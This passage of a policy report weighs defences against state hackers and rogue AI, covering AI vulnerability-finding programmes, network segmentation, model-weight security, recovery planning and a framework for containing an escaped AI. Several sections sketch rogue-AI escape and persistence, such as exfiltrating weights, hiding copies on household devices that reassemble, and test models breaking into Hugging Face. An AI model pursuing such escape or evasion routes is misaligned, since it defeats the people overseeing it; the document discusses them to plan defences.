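The water agency removed most of its plan's failures by deciding in advance when to change course. A resilience plan can likewise specify what evidence about the attacker would trigger a change. Assumption-based planning, another RAND method that Davis describes, is one way to pick these signposts. Fierce critics list the assumptions a plan depends on, identify those that could fail, and name the signs that they are failing. A resilience plan might assume that backups will be clean, that defenders will have access to AI models as good as the attacker's, and that an attack will end within weeks.

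The changes below are suggestions, and the first three concern the years before an attack.

| Signpost | What it suggests | Change prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|
| New AI models in tests more often continue an attack after clear evidence that the target is real | Loss of control is becoming likelier | Move part of the next budget to alignment and control |
| A developer reports the theft of model weights | A state or criminal group may soon run the model, and closing its accounts will not stop it | Test critical networks against that model at once |
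| Investigators find a rival's hackers in power networks, where they have stolen nothing | A state may be preparing for a war | Put more into deterrence and military communications |
| During an attack, activity stops soon after a private message to a government | Somebody may be in command | Keep talking, and delay retaliation |
| During an attack, cleaned systems are infected again | The attack is persistent, whoever began it | Restore sites in isolated groups and stop reconnecting them |

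The signs during an attack are ambiguous, because a state can let its agents keep running to make the attack look like an accident, and a rogue AI can go quiet. The last change therefore depends on the reinfection rather than on a judgement about who is responsible, so engineers can act while investigators are still arguing. An adversary that knew the thresholds could stay just below them, so a government should keep some of them secret and review the others often. The water agency's five-year interval between reviews would be far too long when new AI models appear every few months.

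An adaptive plan needs rules for spending less as well as more. Davis describes a climate strategy that begins with a crash programme to cut pollution and relaxes the timetable if costs run too high. This strategy gave acceptable results in almost all the futures tested, whereas an unconditional crash programme was justified in only a few. A government could similarly slow its purchases of a protective measure if repeated exercises showed that the measure did not shorten outages.

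Waiting for a signpost is safe only if the government can finish the response before the attack comes. It can move research money within a budget year and change the rules for reconnecting networks in a day, but it may have to order large transformers and train repair crews years ahead.

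## Which protections for software, networks and AI developers work against both?

Rewriting old software or replacing a country's cryptography takes years, so a government has to start before it knows who will attack. Starting early makes sense if the measure works whoever the attacker is, and the intrusions of 2025 and 2026 help test whether it does. In those cases the intruder found a flaw or a weak password, collected credentials, moved from machine to machine, and then copied or deleted something. A measure that blocks one of these steps works against every attacker who needs that step, but states and rogue AIs can each skip different ones.

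### Finding and fixing flaws with AI

An AI model can search a program's source code for mistakes that would let an intruder in, show that they are real and draft a repair. Once users install the repair, the flaw is closed to every attacker. On CyberGym, an academic test, models went from finding under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

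In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets organisations that maintain important software search it for flaws with the Claude Mythos Preview model before attackers have a comparable tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. By October Anthropic had counted 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That count comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

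Repairs have lagged far behind the discovery of flaws, above all in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 serious flaws in open-source projects. Reviewers had checked 1,752 and found that 1,587 were real. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report them more slowly.

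The gap has since widened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from a company that tracks software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings. On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. In the previous eight weeks it had gained about 215 findings a day and one fix every four days. The ledger probably misses some fixes. Anthropic updates it in occasional batches and had claimed 421 fixes by September, which VulnCheck could not reconcile with the ledger. Even 421 would be under 2% of the findings at the time. Many findings also await checking, and some are duplicates or minor.

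In October Anthropic began sending security findings to willing open-source maintainers without human review, because its reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that outside testers had checked 97 serious findings from an early version of this service. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine duplicates and one was wrong. But a model can correctly identify odd behaviour and still be wrong about whether it is dangerous. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities and had confirmed six as low severity.

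VulnCheck also counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic, and attackers are known to have used only two. It takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But the flaws may have been fixed before attackers could use them, and the count of two would not include a flaw that a state was saving for a war.

OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, in May 2026. By June its scanner had covered 30,000 codebases and automatically marked more than 500,000 findings as fixed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026). Automatic marking is weaker evidence of a fix than a maintainer's confirmation. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a branch of Daybreak that does more to address the shortage of people by having security engineers review findings and help with patches. In its first week,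 with 19 projects, the engineers found hundreds of genuine bugs and 51 issues, of which maintainers quickly fixed 19, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*.

Before either programme existed, Brundage's *Operation Patchlight* proposed a national effort costing $2.4 billion over three years. The government would encourage AI companies to give defenders early access to their models and fund open-source security groups to use them. The companies have since provided some of this access themselves, and OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised use over six months to local governments, infrastructure operators and others. Money is harder to find for the people who check vulnerability reports, repair software and install patches. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that early access gives defenders a head start, which they will waste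 unless they can triage vulnerabilities and distribute fixes.

Protections are hardest to distribute to the systems whose failure would do the most harm. Xage, a security vendor, cites US government guidance that industrial control systems often run for more than 20 years and that their operators may have to wait for planned maintenance to install a patch. A hurried patch can cause an outage, as the NSA found in November 2026. Many operators of life-safety services also lack the resources or information to protect themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* calls such defenders "cyber-poor". Yet more than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

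How much a partial repair helps depends more on the attacker's skill than on whether the attacker is a state or a rogue AI. Suppose a hospital's network has 100 usable flaws and an intruder has a 5% chance of finding each one. The intruder's chance of finding at least one is 99.4%. If the hospital repairs 90 of the flaws, that chance falls to 40%. But after the same repairs, an intruder with a 50% chance of finding each flaw would still have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one.

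A rival state may have collected unknown software flaws for years, and each repair can make part of that collection worthless. Unlike a state, a rogue AI from a leading laboratory might not need a collection, because it could search for flaws as well as the defenders' best model. It might also gain access to the laboratory's own list of unrepaired flaws, so that list needs as much protection as the model.

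### Rewriting code to remove a class of flaws

Fixing flaws one at a time leaves their usual source in place. In the older languages C and C++, a programmer can accidentally let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for some data. An attacker can then use carefully made input to overwrite neighbouring memory and take control of the program. Bradley and Sastry's *The Great Refactor* cites estimates that about 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ codebases come from memory errors. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these errors because its compiler does not build programs that break its memory rules.

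Bradley and Sastry propose using AI to translate important open-source libraries into Rust. The target is 100 million lines by 2030 for $100 million, according to daily.dev's summary of an IEEE Spectrum article. A dollar a line is cheap if the translations work. According to the same summary, AI can reliably translate programs of up to about 5,000 lines with human oversight, though newer models have probably raised that limit. The translation also has to preserve everything the old program did correctly, and maintainers who know C may struggle to look after the Rust code.

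By late 2026, automated translation of C code into Rust was still mostly at the stage of research and proposals. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme to develop it, and DARPA's *TRACTOR* argues that bug-finding tools are not enough. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes an experimental translator and acknowledges that no universal, deterministic tool exists yet. Companies have good reason to secure their own code, but few have reason to pay for rewriting a library that everybody shares, so such rewrites are a plausible use of public money.

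Memory-safe code helps equally against a state or a rogue AI that breaks in through memory-safety flaws. It would have stopped few of the intrusions by Claude and Gemini models in 2026, which mostly began with weak passwords or exposed credentials. It is most useful against expert attackers, which today are mostly states but would also include a more capable rogue AI.

### Dividing networks and limiting credentials

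Most organisations cannot rewrite their software, but they can limit what an intruder gains from one successful break-in. Segmentation divides a network into parts with a checkpoint between them, so that a computer in the billing office cannot connect directly to the machines that control a pump. Limiting credentials means giving each person and program only the access needed for the current task, for as short a time as possible. A stolen credential that expires after an hour, for example, is useless to an attacker who waits until the next day to use it. Together these measures make it harder for an intruder to collect credentials and move through the network.

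In the hospital example, suppose patient records sit behind three independent barriers, and the weaker intruder has a 40% chance of passing each one. That intruder then has about a 6% chance of reaching the records. The stronger intruder still reaches them more than 99% of the time, because every barrier contains the same kind of flaw. Segments protect best when they do not all depend on the same software or administrator's password.

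Narrower credentials would have restricted the agents at Hugging Face and the Mythos 5 model that reached a security company's database, just as they would restrict human hackers. Anthropic's May report on Glasswing recommends requiring a second proof of identity, tightening default settings and keeping full logs, because these controls work even if a patch arrives late.

A rogue AI agent may start with valid credentials, as an administrator recruited by a rival state does, so companies need to limit their own agents' access as strictly as their staff's. An agent that writes code should not be able to approve its own changes or read the payroll, however well it has behaved. As companies give agents wider access to save time, they lose part of this protection.

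The main drawbacks are staff time and inconvenience. Engineers have to work out which machines need to communicate, and a mistaken rule can stop a doctor from opening a patient's record. The methods are old and widely available, so organisations could adopt them faster than a new programming language, but the intrusions of 2026 suggest that many have not.

### Locks that software cannot open

Some machines can kill people if they carry out the wrong command. Hardware-enforced authorisation requires a physical act, such as turning a key or pressing a button beside the machine, before any dangerous action. A separate circuit can also enforce a limit, for example by cutting power to a motor that spins too fast. These protections act at the last step of an attack, when access to a computer turns into physical damage. They would still work if the stronger intruder in the hospital example had broken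 through every software barrier.

A physical lock protects equipment only if operators use it properly, as an attack in 2017 showed. Intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant used malware called Triton to tamper with the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. The malware needed the controllers' physical key switch to be in the programming position. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, later advised customers to leave the switch in that position only while changing the program. The US Treasury later blamed a Russian government research institute for its part in the attack.

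A rogue AI with no body or human helper could not turn a physical key that must be used on site to approve a change. It would have to deceive or pay somebody there, so the most dangerous actions should require two people who check the order through separate channels. A state could also send a saboteur or bomb the plant, so the key protects better against rogue AI. It also slows work, because somebody must travel to a remote pumping station to approve a change that an engineer could have made from a desk.

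Industrial plants have used such locks for decades. For the robots and vehicles that worried RAND's players, physical switches were only a suggestion.

### Replacing broken cryptography

Computers rely on cryptography to keep messages secret and to check where software updates and remote commands come from. If an attacker could forge the digital signature on an update, the update system would deliver malware to everyone who installs updates promptly.

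HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that future quantum computers could not forge. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack, found with Mythos Preview, that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. If a scheme has 128 bits of strength, halving it means an attack takes about 2^64 steps instead of 2^128. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), Claude needed about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs, and people mainly managed the project and checked the computations. PostQuantum.com reported in September that HAWK's designers had withdrawn it the day after the announcement.

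Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its failure did little harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the competition, reviews candidates in public so that weaknesses are found before adoption. Researchers had previously broken another candidate with a laptop in about an hour.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not publish their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how close a practical attack is. Tsai (2026) reports in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, had been briefed and told people to assume the flaws affect RSA and elliptic-curve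 cryptography, two widely used families.

Replacing a broken cryptographic method quickly requires preparation, which engineers call crypto-agility. An organisation first lists every place where it uses cryptography. It then changes its programs to call a separate component for signing or encryption, so that engineers can replace that component without rewriting the programs. They test the new method alongside the old one, then stop accepting the old one. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that this agility is a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm. HAWK is evidence for this, because it belonged to the new generation of schemes that organisations are adopting to be safer.

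Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own migrations, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. If two of the most capable software companies need months, a water company will probably need longer. According to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A government can avoid adding to that problem at little cost by buying only equipment whose cryptography it can update. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, argued in July that this was about the best time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the move to new methods had already begun.

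States gain more than rogue AIs from broken encryption. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, and new cryptography cannot protect what they have recorded. A rogue AI would probably care less about ten-year-old diplomatic messages, but it could use forged signatures to spread. If it started inside an AI developer's systems, it might hold valid keys and not need to break any encryption.

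### Protecting AI developers from thieves and from their own models

The leading developers now hold undisclosed weaknesses in the internet's cryptography, thousands of unpublished software flaws and the weights of the models that found them. A spy who stole these, or a model that escaped with them, would undermine most of the protections above. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure because no company can defend it alone.

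A RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand.

| Level | Attacker the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking services |
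| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The scale measures protection against people. The insiders it includes at the third level are employees, who have homes, salaries and a legal identity, unlike a model that already runs on the developer's computers. A company could therefore reach a high level against foreign spies and still be poorly protected against its own AI.

Some protections work against both threats because they guard the model's weights, whether a spy or the model itself tries to copy them out. The simplest is a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. It could be copied out in about 17 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte a second. If the hardware allows only a megabyte a second, copying takes more than 11 days, which gives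 staff time to notice.

| Protection | Against a foreign thief | Against a model leaving its developer's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware limit on outgoing data | Strong | Strong |
| Few copies of the weights, on few machines | Strong | Strong, if the model's work gives it no access to those machines |
| Two people must approve any copying, using physical keys | Strong | Strong, if no AI can approve on their behalf |
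| Logs on a separate system | Helps detection | Helps detection, if the model cannot alter them |
| Encryption of stored weights | Strong | Weak, because a running model's weights are already decrypted |
| Checks on unfamiliar logins and incoming traffic | Useful | Weak, because the model starts inside with a familiar account |
| Vetting of staff | Useful | None |

These ratings are judgements about how the protections work, since nobody has published a test of them against both threats.

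A model can do harm even if its weights stay in place. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. Developers therefore also need tight limits on what models under test can reach, and people who can stop a run at any hour. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to The Inquirer (2026).

There is little public evidence of which security levels AI developers have reached. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter standard that included limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to model weights. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That falls short of SL4 and, on insiders, of a full SL3. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their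 most capable models, but gave no security level or details. Nothing they published shows that either could withstand a determined intelligence service.

Nevo and colleagues expected protection against the most capable states to need much more investment over several years. Limits on copying models also slow research, because engineers like to move models freely between machines, and a developer in a race may be unwilling to accept delays that its rivals avoid. A government could reduce that pressure by requiring the same protections of every leading developer. Any compliance tests should include one exercise in which the attacker starts outside the company and another in which the attacker starts with an AI agent's access.

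### How evenly the benefit is spread

The ranking below is a judgement of how evenly each measure helps against a state and a rogue AI, with the most even first. It does not measure how much harm each one prevents, so a lock on a chemical plant may save more lives than a better password even though it ranks lower.

| Rank | Measure | Where the benefit falls | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
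| 1 | Dividing networks and limiting credentials | Even, because both attackers need to move and collect access, and both may start with an insider's | Old methods, unevenly used |
| 2 | Finding and fixing flaws with AI | Nearly even; weakens against any very skilled attacker | Finding is fast, while repair and installation lag |
| 3 | Memory-safe code | Nearly even; currently matters most against expert state hackers | Research tools and an ambitious proposal |
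| 4 | Limits on copying model weights | Even for theft and escape, but no help against a model that does harm from where it is | In use at one developer at least; strength against states unproven |
| 5 | Hardware-enforced authorisation | Tilts towards rogue AI, because a state can send people or missiles | Common in industrial plants, only suggested for robots |
| 6 | Replaceable cryptography | Tilts towards states, which collect secrets for years | Urgent migration under way |
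| 7 | Staff vetting and outer defences at AI developers | Mostly states and criminals | Strength against top state services unproven |

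## Does the capacity to recover pay off whatever the cause?

Patches, divided networks and physical locks make a break-in less likely, but some attacks will get past them, and some outages begin without an attack. Recovery capacity is likely to help whatever the cause, if only because a patient on a ventilator needs the electricity back before anyone has worked out why it failed. Past disruptions mostly support this, although an outage is harder to end if an intruder is still on the network.

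### What shortened past outages

In December 2015 hackers took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian power companies, opened circuit breakers and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The hackers had also wrecked the equipment that linked the control rooms to the substations, so staff were still switching by hand more than two months later. The companies recovered quickly because their breakers had manual controls and their staff knew how to use them.

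In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over that blackout and over NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017 and wiped computers around the world. The shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that staff rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and meanwhile handled about 80% of normal volumes, largely by hand. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that Maersk had backups of most of its servers but not of its domain controllers, the machines that record who may use the network. It found one intact copy in Ghana, on a machine that a power cut had disconnected before the malware arrived, which gave it the protection an offline backup is designed to provide.

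Accidents have caused similar damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled flights for five days and put its losses at $500 million. ABC News in Australia reported that the outage might cost the country's businesses more than a billion Australian dollars.

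The grounding of American flights on 13 November 2026 was also an accident. A newly installed router overwhelmed the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) network (Richardson, 2026, *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*). The agency's head blamed a contractor who had been trying to fix a network problem (Chappell, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*). The ground stop lasted about five hours (CBS News, 2026, *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*), but airlines cancelled nearly 20,000 flights. Restoring a network does not put aircraft and crews back where the timetable needs them. Bengio and colleagues give a similar example from New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when airports reopened fairly quickly but flights were still delayed because road and rail delays kept airline staff from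 getting to work.

Four cases are a small sample, and none involved an attack by an AI. The length of each outage seems to have depended less on who or what caused it than on whether a clean copy existed, whether people could do the work by hand, and how many machines someone had to fix in person. A rogue AI that wiped computers once and then stopped would leave much the same repair job as NotPetya did.

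### Preparing to work without the network

Governments have begun to ask operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to run in isolation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages them to be able to cut their vital control systems off from the internet and other networks for three months while keeping essential services running, and to be able to rebuild those systems rapidly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced its own version in May 2026, which asks for isolated operation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

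Both are plans, and neither shows that a utility could do it. Three months is a long time for a water company that orders its treatment chemicals online and relies on a vendor to adjust its pumps remotely. To find out what would break, the company has to list all its outside connections and then disconnect them in a test. American water utilities share security information through WaterISAC, and its *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* recommends doing this in stages and keeping a paper copy of the plan, since a plan stored on the network may be lost if the network goes down.

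Operators should also practise restoring their backups onto blank machines. This would have exposed a gap like Maersk's, whose backups did not include its domain controllers. Operators should keep copies from several dates, because if an intruder hid for months, the recent copies will be compromised too. Good backups also let a ransomware victim rebuild without paying.

Spare equipment matters when an attack has damaged hardware, as in Ukraine, but it is expensive to keep. Spares stored beside the power station they serve may burn with it. A rival state can also bomb the store, so preparing for an attack by a state means dispersing the spares, which raises the cost.

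Repair crews need a separate communications system as much as officials do. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) describes CISA's initiative as preparation for a conflict in which an enemy attacks control systems while communications are failing. Separate radios and a list of agreed contacts would work equally well in a storm. They would also help against a rogue AI that can imitate a manager's voice, if staff have agreed on a way to check who is calling.

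People lose the skills needed for manual operation if they never use them. A company that hands its control room to AI agents and lets its experienced operators retire may save money every year until the agents fail or have to be switched off. It should therefore include regular manual shifts in the cost of automation.

Food and medicine become urgent once an outage lasts for days, because suppliers rely on computers to decide what goes where. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could bring supply chains close to collapse. Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, but finds that no state has acted on their work. Even a modest stock lasts longer if some deliveries continue, so a city with ten days of insulin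 would have enough for 20 if half the usual deliveries still arrived. The same stock would also help in a flood, a strike or a war.

### One restoration or several

The value of being able to recover depends partly on whether the intruder has gone. Suppose, for illustration, that an outage costs a country $2 billion a day, and that backups, spares and trained crews cut the time to restore service from 20 days to five. After an accident, or an attack that is not repeated, the country has to restore service only once, so preparation reduces the loss from $40 billion to $10 billion.

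Now suppose an intruder is still on the network, and each restoration has a 60% chance of being undone. The country needs one restoration for certain, a second with probability 0.6, a third with probability 0.36, and so on:

expected restorations = 1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

| Situation (illustrative figures) | Expected restorations | Expected loss, unprepared | Expected loss, prepared | Saving |
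|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing undoes the repair | 1 | $40 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| An intruder may undo it | 2.5 | $100 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion |

Preparation saves two and a half times as much against the persistent intruder, but the remaining loss is also two and a half times as large. A government could be pleased with the money saved and still be unable to survive the remaining $25 billion loss. The arithmetic in this example is the same whether the intruder is a state's hackers or copies of a rogue AI.

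The saving also determines how much the government should be willing to pay. If preparation costs $3 billion, it pays for itself when the chance of such an outage is above 10% if there is no persistent intruder, or above 4% if there is one.

The example assumes that fast repairs are no easier to undo than slow ones. Fast repairs may be easier to undo if crews restore from a backup that contains the intruder or reconnect machines before checking them. With these numbers, though, the expected loss from a five-day restoration would stay below the unprepared country's $100 billion unless the chance of its being undone reached 90%.

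Slowing down to remove the intruder is still worthwhile. Suppose three extra days of cleaning per restoration cut the chance of failure from 60% to 20%. The expected number of restorations falls to 1.25, each takes eight days, and the expected loss drops from $25 billion to $20 billion. Cleaning this effective is worth up to five extra days per restoration. After an accident those days would be wasted, at $2 billion each, so in this decision knowing the cause, or at least whether an intruder remains, is worth money.

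The calculation also leaves out supplies. If each restoration uses a third of the country's spare parts, the country can manage three, and there is about a 22% chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) that it will need a fourth.

### Shutting down one's own systems

Gruetzemacher gives another reason to invest in recovery, which applies before the damage is complete. The paper offers a framework for responding after an AI system has escaped control, but only in cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

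Gruetzemacher divides the serious cases into accidental and adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, nothing is working against the people in charge. For example, many AI agents in trading or logistics might react to one another so quickly that they drain a market or a power supply before anyone can step in. The right tool is a circuit-breaker, an automatic cut-off like those that halt stock markets in a crash, which disconnects the systems from one another and which engineers can soon reset. In an adversarial case, a rogue AI deliberately resists human control and adapts to whatever its opponents do. Officials then have to authorise each step of an escalating response, and they should not relax a step until they have confirmed that it is safe to do so.

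The response has two stages. Containment takes away what the AI needs to operate, which may be data centres, networks, robots, factories or electricity. Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes by severity:

- **Class 0** stays within a single facility, such as a developer shutting down one data centre.
- **Class 1** restricts infrastructure more widely, by closing regions of cloud computing or parts of the network.
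- **Class 2** is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power, that would itself be a catastrophe.

Once the threat is contained, officials have to remove it before they switch things back on. Otherwise, Gruetzemacher writes, relaxing the measures "resets the clock". A rogue AI might have hidden parts of its weights on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news for signs of recovery and then reassembles the system. Defenders might use another AI to search for these copies, but nobody has shown that this would work, and the second AI might have to be as unconstrained as the first. The surest remedy is to replace the computers and network equipment, or leave them disconnected. A country that does neither may face repeated restorations, as in the example above.

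Recovery capacity has an additional benefit here. A leader who expects a blackout to kill thousands of people will hesitate to order one, perhaps until it is too late. If hospitals have their own power and cities have food, a blackout does less harm, and Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order it. Gruetzemacher also thinks a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI that was weighing its chances of taking control.

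The earlier figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose a rogue AI would do $100 billion of damage if left alone, and a shutdown would stop it completely but cause an outage like the one in the example. Without preparation, the shutdown costs $40 billion, so it is worth ordering only if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 40%. With preparation, it costs $10 billion, and the threshold falls to 10%. Under a similar rule from Gruetzemacher, the damage that justifies a class of containment should be roughly as large as the damage the containment would do.

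The benefit arises mainly with rogue AI because of where the attacker operates. A rogue AI on American servers stops running when those servers lose power. A foreign intelligence service has its staff and computers in its own country, and a government that blacked out its own cities to stop it would be inflicting the damage the enemy wanted. Even with AI, the benefit is limited to adversarial cases, as Gruetzemacher notes in the paper, because in other cases a circuit-breaker trips automatically and no leader has to find the courage to use it.

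However, the claim is too narrow for networks. Operators can shut out a foreign intruder by disconnecting, and CISA's programme is built on that idea. The American Hospital Association (2026) explains that isolating control systems could allow essential services to continue in an emergency instead of shutting down completely. A utility that can run alone for weeks can therefore disconnect early in a confrontation with China, with little disruption to its customers. Preparing for isolation helps against both threats, while preparing for a deliberate blackout helps mainly against a rogue AI.

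The claim may also be too optimistic about rogue AI. Cutting the power in one country does not stop copies running in another, and in the mixed case a stolen model may be running on a rival's protected servers. Gruetzemacher accepts that no country could manage a widely distributed incident alone and lists the omission of international coordination among the framework's main limitations. The framework also doesn't cover how officials would detect and verify a loss of control. This is a serious gap because the framework calls for extremely high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown, and Gruetzemacher concedes that officials may not reach it quickly.

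Nobody has tested whether preparation makes leaders more willing to act, but the FAA's ground stop offers a little support for the idea. According to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, the agency stopped flights "out of an abundance of caution" after a technical problem. The previous nationwide stop, in January 2023, followed the failure of a system that sends notices to pilots, as PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026) recalls, and the one before that followed the September 11 attacks. Officials have thus taken the same step after an attack and after two malfunctions. But grounded aircraft are safe and airlines know how to start flying again, whereas a city without power is in danger and few grid operators have ever restarted a whole country's grid.

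A lower threshold for shutting down also means more shutdowns for false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, a leader might black out a region nine times needlessly for each blackout that stopped an attack. Giving someone the power to order these shutdowns is also dangerous.

### The biological parallel

A virus spreads the same way whoever released it, so defences against disease are a natural comparison. Some of these defences are also recovery measures, since a power company cannot restore service if its crews are ill or afraid to come to work.

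Fist, Khan and colleagues propose several such defences for the United States in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen customers and sequences, so that nobody could simply buy the genes of a dangerous pathogen. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system that reads all the genetic material in samples from travellers, wastewater and hospitals, so it can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. The national stockpile would hold enough respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air) to hand out on the first day of a pandemic. The government would also fund large trials of cleaning air with far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light, and with glycol vapours.

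Fist and colleagues argue for starting now because AI does not speed up attack and defence equally. Attackers mostly lack knowledge, including the practical tricks that laboratory workers learn by doing, and AI can supply some of it. It cannot as quickly supply the factories, stocks and equipment in buildings that defenders mostly lack. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still dispute how much AI helps novices, and that tests up to mid-2025 had found no significant effect. Models have improved at biology since then.

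The published proposals do not compare these defences by type of attacker, so the ratings below are judgements based on what each attacker would need.

| Defence | Hostile state | Terrorist group | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Weak, because a state can make DNA in its own laboratories | Strong, if every supplier takes part | Useful while the AI needs outside suppliers, though it may deceive them |
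| Sequencing-based surveillance | Useful, but simultaneous releases leave less time to respond | Useful | Useful, with the same limit as for a state |
| Respirators | Equal against anything people breathe in | Equal | Equal |
| Air cleaning | Equal, and works before anyone detects an attack | Equal | Equal |

Screening differs from the other defences because it blocks a step that only some attackers need. At least until it controls automated laboratories, a rogue AI would have to order materials and persuade or pay somebody to do the laboratory work, which makes it more like a terrorist group than a state. The other defences act on the pathogen or the air, so they come closer to working whatever the cause than almost any measure against cyberattack.

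A rival state and a rogue AI may still choose different weapons. A government has to worry that a contagious disease will spread back to its own population, so it might prefer something that does not spread, or vaccinate its soldiers first. A rogue AI cannot fall ill, so it might be more willing to release a disease that spreads without limit. Early warning and respirators would then be more valuable against a rogue AI, even though they work no better against it.

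The surveillance costs little compared with its possible benefit. If early warning saved $100 billion in a serious pandemic (an illustrative figure), spending $80 million a year would be worthwhile as long as such a pandemic came more often than once in 1,250 years. Natural outbreaks alone probably meet that condition. Whether a warning would save that much is uncertain, because it would do little unless officials acted on it and had respirators to hand out. Air cleaning would also reduce ordinary infections every winter, but its effect in real buildings will remain uncertain until someone runs large trials.

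### Measuring resilience

A government that has bought backups, radios and respirators will want to know how well prepared it is. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a method for countries, borrowed from research on natural disasters. It sorts indicators into three groups:

- **Vulnerability** covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services or an unhealthy population.
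- **Coping capacity** covers what a country can use straight after a shock, such as response teams and stocks of medicine.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term policies that reduce the risk, such as training security staff and screening DNA orders.

Many of the indicators are indirect. For instance, the number of a country's users on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could stand in for its supply of cybersecurity professionals. Users are easy to count, but a country with many web designers would score well even if it had nobody who could restart a power station.

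Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia with public data. They found room for improvement in several areas, including medical stockpiles and the number of government bodies that meet basic security requirements. They did not attempt an overall score. They could not tell whether Australia's results were good enough because they had no agreed ideal or comparable figures for other countries. Much of the data was also out of date, and they found no cybersecurity index with the detail they needed.

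The trial covered cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control but left it out because nobody had defined it well enough to measure a society's readiness for it. The method therefore cannot yet show whether a country is as well prepared for a rogue AI as for a rival state, and the case for resilience depends on that comparison.

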